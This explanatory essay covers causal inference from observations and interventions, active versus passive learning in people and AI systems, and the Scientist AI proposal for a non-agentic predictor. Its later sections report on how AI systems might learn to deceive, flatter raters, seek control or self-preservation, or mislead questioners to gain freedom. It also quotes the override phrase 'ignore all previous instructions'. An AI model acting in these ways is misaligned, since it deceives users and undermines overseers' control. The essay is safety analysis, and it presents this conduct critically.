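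| Records the model read | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is expected, because observations alone can't identify the effect. The four reversals in the last row are about as many as chance variation in the records would cause even for a perfect reader. The middle row is worrying because these models had records of the right experiments and still predicted in 19 worlds that raising X would lower Y.

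Xun then changed the records without retraining the model. Doubling the number of interventions did not help. When Xun erased the observations, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds, and its average predicted effect rose from −9% to 56% of the true effect. In a larger test with four interventions each time, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds when it read one observation, 22 when it read two and 17 when it read four.

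When the models read only observations at test time, raising the share of interventional examples in training did not consistently change the direction of their predicted effects. It made those effects larger, but they had the same sign as the misleading correlation.

However, X raised Y in all 50 worlds and in all the training worlds, so a model could get the direction right by always predicting a positive effect. Xun found that the models had partly learned to do this. The model trained on interventions alone predicted a positive effect in 24 of 27 worlds adapted from CLadder in which the true effect was negative. Some of its 41 successes may therefore come more from this tendency than from the records, and the recovery after Xun erased the observations may have the same cause.

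Retraining with equal proportions of positive and negative effects gives better evidence. The model that read only interventions now predicted effects averaging 74% of their true size, which it could not have done by always assuming one sign. The model that also read observations predicted almost no effect, rather than the reversed effect it had predicted before. So the observations did interfere with learning from the experiments.

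The main models had about 26 million parameters and read rows of numbers instead of prose. A version with 930 million parameters still reversed the effect in 14 of 44 worlds when it read records of both observations and interventions, compared with 3 of 50 when it read only interventions. Its predictions were also much weaker in both cases. These results leave open whether a leading language model would make the same mistake with a medical review. Giving it the trial reports with and without the observational studies would test this. Deleting observations is not a good general remedy, because they can add information to a trial, as the casino's ordinary win rates did for gamblers who knew the win rates from randomized play.

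### A theorem about what language models cannot infer

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that the usual ways of training and prompting language models can never make them reliable at this kind of inference. Their kernel obstruction theorem concerns predictors that represent each text as a fixed vector φ and score it as w·φ, where training adjusts the weights w but not φ. Let B be the maximum norm allowed for w, let κ be the norm of the vectors, and suppose that two candidate answers have vectors φ₁ and φ₂ with cosine similarity at least 1 − δ.

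1. The scores differ by w·(φ₁ − φ₂), which is at most B times the length of φ₁ − φ₂.
2. The squared length of φ₁ − φ₂ is 2κ² minus 2κ² times the cosine similarity, so it is at most 2κ²δ.
3. The scores therefore differ by at most Bκ√(2δ).

If B is 10, κ is 1 and δ is 0.0002, the two scores can differ by no more than 0.2. If a reliable choice requires a difference of 1, B would have to be at least 50. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the texts for the right and wrong answers share nearly all their words, so the required B grows without limit. (The second step needs the two vectors to have the same length, a condition missing from the published theorem. Two vectors that point the same way but differ in length have a δ of zero and can still get different scores.)

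The inequality is sound with that condition, but it applies to language models only if they are predictors of this type. Roy and Parbhoo assume that training leaves a model's internal features almost unchanged, though they acknowledge that a model could in principle learn new ones. A system that carries out a procedure can tell similarly worded inputs apart, just as anyone adding up two long sums that differ in a single digit will get different totals. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's models followed the PC algorithm as set out in their prompts, and the results are hard to reconcile with a general limit on prompting.

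The chain V1→V2→V3 and the fork V1←V2→V3 are Markov equivalent, as Verma and Pearl's argument from Bayes' rule shows, so no learner could choose between them from a list of correlations. Roy and Parbhoo, who use the pair to illustrate the problem, say that the two are not Markov equivalent and that they have identical descriptions but require opposite answers. But Corr2Cause does not require a learner to choose between them, because it counts a claim that holds in only one of the two as invalid. The example therefore shows a limit of the evidence, not of language models.

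Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution is a program that queries a language model about interventions. The model first generates several candidate causal graphs. The program picks a question for which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether setting V1 changes V3, and takes the majority of three answers from the model. It then raises the probability of the graphs that match the majority answer and repeats the process with another question. Roy and Parbhoo prove that this procedure finds the true graph quickly if the model answers correctly more than half the time.

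Nobody sets V1 at any point in this procedure. The model has only the original list of correlations, which is the same for the chain and the fork, so it must give the same answers, on average, whichever graph is true. If the two graphs are equally common, it will be right half the time, and the condition of the proof fails. Even so, with the assumed error rate of 10%, each answer in favour of the chain multiplies its odds by nine. Three such answers raise the chain's probability from 50% to 99.9% without any new evidence about the switches.

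The procedure raised scores on Corr2Cause. GLM-5.1, the best of the models, went from an F1 of 34 to 93. The procedure added no new data, so the gain must come from better use of the premises, much as it did when other researchers split the problem into steps. Roy and Parbhoo also report an advantage on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables, where GLM-5.1 reached 83% accuracy with the procedure. By their description, every claim in that test is invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would score 100%.

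Asking a language model about the effects of an intervention could be more useful when the variables are familiar. A model trained on text about altitude and temperature can predict what would happen to the temperature if somebody carried a thermometer up a mountain, drawing on measurements that people have made. A program could combine many such answers into a causal graph. If nobody has ever changed the variable in question, though, the training text contains no such result, and someone has to do the experiment.

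## What a learner gains by choosing its own experiments

A person can learn from an experiment that someone else runs. Under certain conditions, Bayes' rule implies that a person who watches experiments learns as much from them as the person who chose them. In practice, people and machines that choose their own experiments usually learn more, so at least one of those conditions must often fail.

### How the actor's choices cancel out

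Suppose an actor runs a series of tests on a system, and an observer sees every test and every result. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about how the system works, aₜ for the test at step t, yₜ for its result and hₜ for all the earlier tests and results. The actor picks each test on the basis of hₜ alone, perhaps with the help of a coin, with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). If θ is true, the probability of the whole record is

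P(record | θ) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(yₜ | do(aₜ), hₜ, θ), multiplied over the steps t

and by Bayes' rule the probability of θ given the record is

P(θ | record) = P(θ) × P(record | θ) / Σ P(θ′) × P(record | θ′), summed over the hypotheses θ′

The factors π(aₜ | hₜ) are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel from the fraction, leaving only the prior beliefs and each hypothesis's predictions. An observer who starts with the same beliefs as the actor therefore reaches the same conclusion, even without knowing how the actor chose the tests.

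Suppose three switches are equally likely to form the chain V1→V2→V3 or the fork V1←V2→V3. Somebody turns V1 on by hand, and V3 is then on. After V1 is turned on, V3 is on 82% of the time in the chain and 50% of the time in the fork, so the probability of the chain rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50), or 62%. If the actor had a 30% chance of picking this test, we multiply both numbers by 0.3 and still get 62%.

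The answer changes if the actor has looked at the wiring, so already knows the structure, and picks V1 90% of the time in the chain but only 30% of the time in the fork. The choice of test is then evidence about the structure, in addition to the test's result. An observer who knows the actor's habits should raise the probability of the chain from 62% to (0.9 × 0.82) / (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.50), or 83%, while one who doesn't know them should stay at 62%. The gamblers who treated their own intentions as evidence also benefited from knowing something about their choices that an onlooker didn't.

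Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, argue that learning from one's own choices is "not simply a special case of passive learning". The cancellation argument narrows the possible sources of the difference. An actor can gain from private knowledge, and from choosing tests that suit its own uncertainty, which may differ from the observer's. Real learners also use evidence imperfectly, and they may use it better when they chose the tests.

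### Tests that fit the learner's own uncertainty

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that shows how much the choice of test can matter. The task uses a machine and four objects, each of which may be a "nexiom". Under a disjunctive rule, the machine switches on if any nexiom is on it. Under a conjunctive rule, it switches on only if all the nexioms are on it. The 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules make 32 hypotheses.

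Samiei and colleagues measure what a test reveals by its information gain. If a test leaves M of N hypotheses standing, the gain is log₂(N/M) bits, so ruling out half of them is worth one bit. Before running a test, a learner can work out its average gain over the possible results. The table gives this average for the first test, on the assumption that all the learner's hypotheses are equally likely and that a set without any nexioms never switches the machine on:

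| Objects tested together | Average gain if the rule is unknown | Average gain if the learner knows the rule is conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.86 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Two | 1.00 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Three | 0.93 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Four | 0.34 bits | 0.34 bits |

A learner that doesn't know the rule should start with two objects, and one that knows the rule is conjunctive should start with three. If either has to watch the other's experiments, some of the tests will be less useful to it than those it would have chosen.

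The difference can grow over a series of tests. Suppose that A and B are the nexioms and the actor tries each of the four objects by itself. Under the disjunctive rule, these tests leave only the correct hypothesis. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine stays off all four times and 13 hypotheses remain, a gain of 1.3 bits out of 5. Testing each of the four groups of three objects instead would have left only the correct hypothesis. An actor who notices the problem can switch to larger groups, and an observer will then benefit too. But if the actor gives up after four failures, the observer can't run more tests itself.

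### People who watch the same tests

Samiei and colleagues asked 306 adults to work out how the machine worked. They used a yoked design, in which one participant chooses the tests and a paired participant only watches the same tests and results. A group of 102 people tested whatever they liked and stopped when they were satisfied. Another 102 each watched the record of one of these people. The remaining 102 proposed tests of their own but received the results of a partner's tests. Half of each group had a machine with a conjunctive rule, and their results were as follows:

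| Participant's role | Identified the exact set of nexioms | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the tests and saw the results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but received a partner's results | 12% | 57% |

Random guessing would find the exact set about 6% of the time and the rule half the time. People generally did better under the disjunctive rule, and again those who chose their own tests did best.

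The watchers had the same evidence as their partners, so missing information can't explain the gap of 24 percentage points. With 51 people in each group, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it either. Part of the gap may have arisen because partners were looking for different things. The researchers described the two possible rules only after the testing had ended, so active participants could pursue whatever idea they had in mind, while their partners may have been thinking of another.

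The third group's result is harder to interpret. If the proposers could see which objects had produced each result, they had the same evidence as the watchers, so thinking about their own proposals must have distracted them. If they couldn't, they would have matched results to the wrong tests, and even a perfect reasoner would have drawn the wrong conclusions. Either way, planning experiments is evidently of little use to a learner who doesn't find out how they turn out.

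Samiei and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that adults learn less when somebody else dictates their interventions. In one experiment, students had to work out which of four coloured lights switched on which others. Those who chose which buttons to press got every answer about a system right 49% of the time. Those who pressed the same buttons on instruction did so 20% of the time, so the physical act of pressing them can't explain the difference.

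In a follow-up, every student saw the same 40 tests and chose none of them. Students got everything right for 85% of the systems when the tests came in a logical order, and for 60% when the order was random. The order would not matter to a perfect reasoner, because the results were equally informative either way, but people have to remember the results and see the point of each test. Clear presentation can therefore make up for some of what an observer loses by not choosing the tests.

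*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) also found that people who intervened chose the correct causal model more often than people who observed, and it ruled out differences in information as the reason. *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* (Markant, Settles and Gureckis) reports that people prefer tests that decide between two possibilities at a time over tests that address all their uncertainty at once. A test that decides between the actor's two favourite explanations may therefore look pointless to an observer who is considering two others.

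How much a learner gains by choosing depends on the problem. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis compared people who selected examples of a category with yoked partners who saw the same examples. The differences in performance depended on the structure of the category. MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the study and again found an advantage for active learning.

### Correcting one's own errors

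In 1963, the psychologists Held and Hein coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one decided where to go. Only that animal developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modeled a machine experiment on this yoked design in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Ostrovski and colleagues paired two neural networks of the same design but with different random starting weights. One network played Atari games and learned from the results. The other trained on the same batches of data in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. This passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. Across 57 games, the two networks' highest-rated actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average.

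Suppose, for example, that in some situation one action is worth 10 and another is worth 8. The active network estimates both correctly and nearly always takes the better one. The passive network estimates the first correctly but puts the second at 11, and its data contain very few examples of the second action to correct this mistake. If it were learning from its own play, it would try that action, get 8 and lower its estimate. The active network's play corrects its own overestimates, but the passive network may overestimate different actions.

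Passive training went badly even when the learner started out skilled. In another experiment, a trained network was frozen, and an identical copy continued training on the games that the frozen network played. Although this data came from the same policy the copy had started with, the copy's performance rapidly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues then looked for the cause. Networks of this kind usually learn partly from their own estimates of future rewards, which can amplify errors. But the gap shrank only a little when the passive network used its partner's estimates instead, and the collapse also occurred when a copy learned directly from the rewards that followed each action. More training on the same data made the passive network worse. The passive network came closer to matching the active one when the active one took random actions more often, which gave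 the data better coverage.

Two other changes to its training helped the passive network. When it learned to reproduce its partner's estimates for all the available actions, including those its partner rarely took, the gap between the two networks shrank greatly and in some games disappeared. It also did much better when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and it matched its partner when half did. It could thus get the corrections it lacked either from its own mistakes or from its partner's estimates for the rarely taken actions.

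These networks had no built-in bias against actions that were rare in their data, so the experiment doesn't establish a limit for passive learners in general. DreamerV3 learned to drive well in simulation from records that included thousands of other drivers' crashes.

### Language models that run experiments

Being allowed to experiment helps only a learner that can choose useful tests and interpret the results. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave two language models between 15 and 50 observations of a system with four to seven variables. The models then had to draw the causal graph, either straight away or after a limited number of interventions. The researchers compared them with the PC algorithm and a simple rule for choosing its interventions. The table gives each method's F1 score for the arrows it drew:

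| Method | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph, no data | 23.6% | – |

The PC algorithm scores poorly without interventions because it leaves an arrow undirected when the observations don't determine its direction. Interventions tripled its score, but neither language model clearly benefited from them. On the systems with the fewest observations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with interventions, although Deb and colleagues tested too few systems to rule out chance. Claude still beat the PC algorithm on those systems, since the algorithm's statistical tests are unreliable on small samples.

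The developers of both models have since released much stronger ones, and even some older models do well on easier problems. In Samiei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 found both the nexioms and the conjunctive rule in 22 of 24 attempts, as did 34 of the 51 people who chose their own tests. DeepSeek's chat model found both in 1 of 24 attempts.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each of the eight tasks allowed up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The model only designed experiments and interpreted results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, released in 2023,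 was 0.03 times as efficient. Because every run used the same coding agent, this roughly 85-fold range comes from how the models chose and interpreted experiments. Which experiments a learner sees can evidently matter a great deal, regardless of who carries them out.

Models were worse than the best experts at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

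Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same run. A model that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. On their measure of error, models have closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. So for problems like these, existing knowledge can replace some experiments, but not all.

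The models in *TasteVal* had a clear goal and a score to improve. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models neither. It placed them in simulated rooms where they could push, throw and hold objects and build instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law differed from the real one. For example, heavy objects might fall more slowly than light ones. The models' only task was to explore freely and report what they learned. Another language model then judged whether each report was correct and supported by the experiments.

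GPT-6 Astra reported a correct and well-supported law in 16.7% of its attempts, and none of the other 11 models did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7% of attempts, but none of its reports had adequate support.

In one of the rooms, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw briefly pauses the force. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start to move by itself, postponed its planned test, and kept measuring the delay until it found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw something similar but continued with its original plan. A reader of Gemini's log could also notice the strange movement, but would find no follow-up tests to explain it.

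Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be unusual, and giving it a clue about the room, raised its success rate to 28.6%. When it couldn't build instruments, its success rate was only 4.8%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions still unanswered.

None of these studies isolates the effect of passive learning. Developers train current language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the models have already learned from the results of their own actions. Their successes therefore don't show that a passive learner could choose experiments equally well, and their failures may not be due to passivity. Chinchilla is a better test because it was trained only to predict text, but it only picked experiments from a list in a simple game.

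### What passivity costs

The capability that a learner gives up by never choosing an experiment depends on what other people have done:

| What the learner may lose | When it loses this | When it loses little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody has run the test that would settle the question | Somebody has run it and reported how |
| Efficiency | The recorded tests suited somebody else's uncertainty | The actor had similar questions and adapted the tests to the results |
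| Correction of its own errors | It misjudges actions that the actor rarely took | The records cover those actions, or somebody explains their effects |
| Discovery | A strange result appears and nobody investigates it | Another investigator follows it up |

A loss of information can be permanent, but a loss of efficiency means only that the learner needs more records than it would if it chose the tests. In some problems, though, the number becomes impractical. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many when the actor follows a rule fixed in advance. For one-step problems, such as choosing between slot machines, a fixed rule is about as good as one that adapts. For longer problems, the number of recorded attempts must grow at least in proportion to

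A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions available in each situation, S is the number of situations, H is the number of steps and ε is how far the learner's results may fall short of the best possible. This holds even for the best fixed rule. Starting from a rule that already performs almost perfectly doesn't remove the exponential growth.

A row of ten rooms, each with two doors, shows where the exponent comes from. In each room, one door leads to the next room and the other ends the attempt. An explorer who remembers past failures makes at most one mistake per room, so they know the whole route after at most ten failed attempts. An explorer who picks doors at random reaches the tenth room once in 512 attempts on average.

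Xiao and colleagues call the second kind of data collection passive, by which they mean that the explorer follows a fixed rule, not that the learner only watches. A learner who only reads the first explorer's records also knows the route after ten failures. Learning takes more tests when nobody adapts them to the results, as with a robot that follows the same program on every trip.

A learner can rely less on other agents to correct its errors or follow up its discoveries. They have no reason to test a belief that only the learner holds, and usually don't know about it. The learner could ask someone to run the test, but if it then learned from the result, it would no longer be passive. The models in *TasteVal* chose which experiments were run, though they never carried one out themselves.

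## The argument that a predictor that never acts is safer

Some AI researchers would choose to accept these losses. They think AI systems become dangerous when training rewards them for the effects of their outputs, because the systems can then learn goals that nobody chose. A system that learned only by explaining a fixed set of records might understand people's goals and plans without having any of its own.

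### Where unwanted goals might come from

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes two sources of such goals. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and because people write in pursuit of goals, the models learn patterns of pursuing goals too. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it solves a problem, completes a task or wins a rater's approval. Raters can fall for flattery and deception, so training for approval can reward both. Bengio adds that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues other goals well may come to pursue these too.

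Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is easier to measure than a hidden goal, and it seems to have more than one source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from pure text predictors to finished assistants. Every text predictor already shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a claim from a reliable source is evidence. But abandoning a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent until developers trained the models as assistants.

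*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often a small model, SmolLM3, validated the user when answering open-ended questions at different stages of training. The share of validating answers rose from 19% to 81% when the model learned to imitate example answers, then fell to 76% when it learned from preferences between answers. Removing the reward for approval would therefore probably not be enough to prevent flattery, because a model can learn to flatter by imitation.

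### From oracles to the Scientist AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An answer can affect the world, and a capable oracle with its own goals could mislead or bribe the people who question it until they gave it more freedom.

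Work on oracles mostly dealt with containing a system that might already have such goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed preventing the goals from forming. Its Scientist AI would learn to model the world, and the training objective would not depend on the AI's interactions with the world. People could use it to suggest scientific hypotheses, check the actions of other AI systems and help build more capable AI safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

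*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a matter of degree, with three components: intelligence, the range of actions available, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Confining an oracle restricts only its actions. The proposed Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few actions available and no preferences about what happens.

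### Recording claims as claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The design's central component, the Predictor, is a passive learner that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

Before training, software rewrites the source material in a process called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the forum post "dexamethasone cures colds" would become a statement that a particular user wrote those words on a particular day, which is true even if dexamethasone doesn't cure colds.

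Whether the drug cures colds becomes a hidden variable, which training has to include among the possible explanations of the post. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. A careful reviewer would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Once the reviewer makes the claim, its probability should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. An advertiser would make the claim either way, so even a million copies of the advertisement should leave the claim's probability at 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, while the Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them.

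This requires the variable for "the claim is true" to depend on whether the claim is true, not just on what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain statements by many people in different languages and contexts. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations of a claim. Such a test could miss a widespread mistake, because a Predictor that had learned the mistake might repeat it in every language. The Predictor would need measurements or other conflicting evidence to correct it.

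### Training towards a posterior

For a statement y in a context x, the ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, each written as a program, and might favour shorter programs. Training minimises a loss J(Q), which measures how far the Predictor Q is from the posterior and is zero only when the two agree on every query.

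If the causes are not identifiable, the posterior reflects that uncertainty. For the three switches that might form a chain or a fork, an onlooker's records don't favour either graph. If the prior gives the two graphs equal weight and excludes all others, the predicted probability that V3 is on after somebody turns V1 on is 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 50%, or 66%. This is wrong whichever graph is correct, but it is the best estimate from those records. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest, though it can be mistaken, because it depends only on the prior, the data and the available models, not on the effects of giving it.

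Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for so many statements, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant hypotheses in plain language, such as the chain and the fork. The Predictor estimates how likely each is, and the final answer averages over them.

### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, developers must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose between saved versions by comparing how well their forecasts turned out after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention and estimates Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), just as it would estimate the effect of a drug.

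Bengio and colleagues let developers add what happened after a release to the dataset for a later training run, so they don't ban every update that depends on a model's deployed outputs. The company that publishes traffic forecasts could train its next model on traffic that its forecasts had influenced, but it could not release ten models and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often.

The formal definition uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if corresponding updates to a predictor and its relabelled copy are equally likely. For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. If a forecast gives a step to the right any probability from 25% to 75%, that becomes the true probability.

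Swapping left and right is a relabelling of this kind. A predictor that respects the symmetry and forecasts a 70% chance of a step right from position 3 must forecast a 30% chance from position −3. It therefore can't draw the marker to position 5 from both places, because that would take a forecast above 50% in each. It could still draw the marker to position 0, which the swap leaves in place, so the symmetry excludes only some goals. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor would almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

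### The guardrail

A program around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harmful event if the user receives the answer and if the user doesn't. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of success, and it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm.

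Suppose the chance of harm without an answer is 1%. The program compares the two on the log-odds scale, on which a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 3.75

Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. If the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold, α, the program withholds the answer. The guardrail takes consequences into account through an explicit rule that people can audit, and its decisions don't feed back into the Predictor's training.

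### The safety bound

The loss is zero only at the posterior, but real training stops before it gets there. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H under the posterior Pₙ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering any question.

They then sort predictors into loss bands, each containing all the predictors whose losses fall within the same narrow range. In slightly simplified notation, their theorem states that at every step of training

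P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The proof starts within each band, where the dangerous share during training is at most C times its starting value, and so at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

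The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The harm occurs only if the Predictor wrongly rates the chatbot's reply as safe at all 10,000 moments. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

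Training could still find such rare predictors if something rewarded steps towards them. Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove any such reward, so that training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The proof does not use consequence-invariance, however. The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and consequence-invariance is meant as a reason to think that C is small.

### How secure the assumptions are

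The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on the mistakes being independent, which Bengio and colleagues assume only as an illustration. Neural networks learn general patterns, so their mistakes on similar questions tend to occur together. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band treated every gradual change in a user's mood as harmless, that single flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be at least 0.001. The driving model Vista failed to predict most real collisions, even though it had no goal that required those errors.

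Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors hardly affect the loss. They therefore require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that such errors raise the loss. But if these questions account for only 1% of the loss, a predictor can be badly wrong about them and still have a low average loss.

R is also hard to measure. It covers bands of predictors with losses as low as a trained predictor's. A network with random weights almost never predicts that well, so researchers couldn't estimate the dangerous share of such a band by generating random networks and testing the ones that fall in it. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and deliberately searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar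 losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it couldn't establish the claim.

The assumption about C concerns whether training favours dangerous predictors over others that are equally accurate. Training regularly finds networks that are extremely rare among random ones, since accurate predictors are extremely rare. The theorem allows for this by comparing predictors only with others in the same band.

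It might do so without any reward for harm. For example, it could be efficient for a network to use the same internal machinery to predict what a persuasive person would say and to answer questions about risk. Nobody knows whether this would happen. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, help identify the more dangerous predictors within a band. If they do, C could be large.

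Even a perfect predictor would need an adequate guardrail. Each answer might raise the log-odds of H by 0.01, well below the threshold. If the effects of 1,000 such answers added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000 and turning a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume, for each application, that the effects don't add up this way. One option is a fixed risk budget that each released answer partly uses up.

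### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers harm from goals or coordinated errors in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm and leave part of the design unfinished:

- The Predictor may make honest mistakes because it has too little data or computing power. Since the posterior also defines which predictors count as dangerous, a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.
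- People may use accurate answers to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and stop public users from asking how an agent, such as an expert chemist, would behave.
- Developers may build an agent around the Predictor. A program could ask it which of 1,000 actions would earn the most money and then carry out the best one.
- No finished algorithm for contextualization exists. The paper specifies what the rewritten data must look like but not how to produce them from billions of documents.

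They also leave out hostile queries, deliberately biased data and the combined effects of several Predictors. Contextualization may help with some hostile queries, because the Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as a command.

The most serious of these gaps is that someone could easily build an agent around the Predictor. An accurate world model already contains the probabilities a planner needs, as Yu showed for robot controllers, so engineers would only have to add a loop that compares actions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the 2025 proposal, concludes that keeping such a loop away from the Predictor is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact." *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Scientist AI as one part of a safe system, which would also need independent verification and controls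 on what it can do.

### Whether a predictor of agents could become one

Critics worry that a network able to predict what a fraudster would do next might develop an internal planner that pursues its own goals and distorts the network's other answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training starts with a random network, which has no coherent goals, and aims at the posterior, which doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. If a hidden planner emerged during training, it would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, and the safety bound covers such patterns whatever their cause. This reply is convincing only to the extent that there is good reason to think C and R are small.

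They also expect the Explainer to make a planner harder to hide. The Predictor assigns a probability to each hypothesis in an explanation, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a misleading argument would tend to increase the loss. But they concede that a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words, in which case someone inspecting its explanations could miss the planner.

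*Oracle AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, reports an older objection that selecting correct beliefs from many incorrect ones is itself optimisation towards a goal. If so, a powerful predictor might try to make the world easier to predict. Doing so would not improve the Predictor's training score, because the training process compares its answers with a fixed dataset that its later effects cannot change. The danger returns if developers use later events to choose between predictors, so the design forbids this.

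### Experiments and competition

Another objection is that good science requires choosing what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues answer that people, or a program around the Predictor, could search databases, run simulations and gather other information. The results would go through contextualization before the Predictor received them.

This would recover some of the lost capability, but the system as a whole would no longer be passive. Developers might also train a component to select the searches by rewarding it for the results of its choices. Bengio and colleagues say that such a component should succeed only by improving predictions, never by changing the world. They accept that their safety argument would not cover training the Predictor itself through such interaction.

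Companies may prefer agents because agents can carry out tasks as well as answer questions about them. Proponents of the Predictor reply that a system built on it can still act, as long as its goals are written in code that people can inspect. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes designing safe agents on this foundation as a later aim. Those agents would need a separate safety argument.

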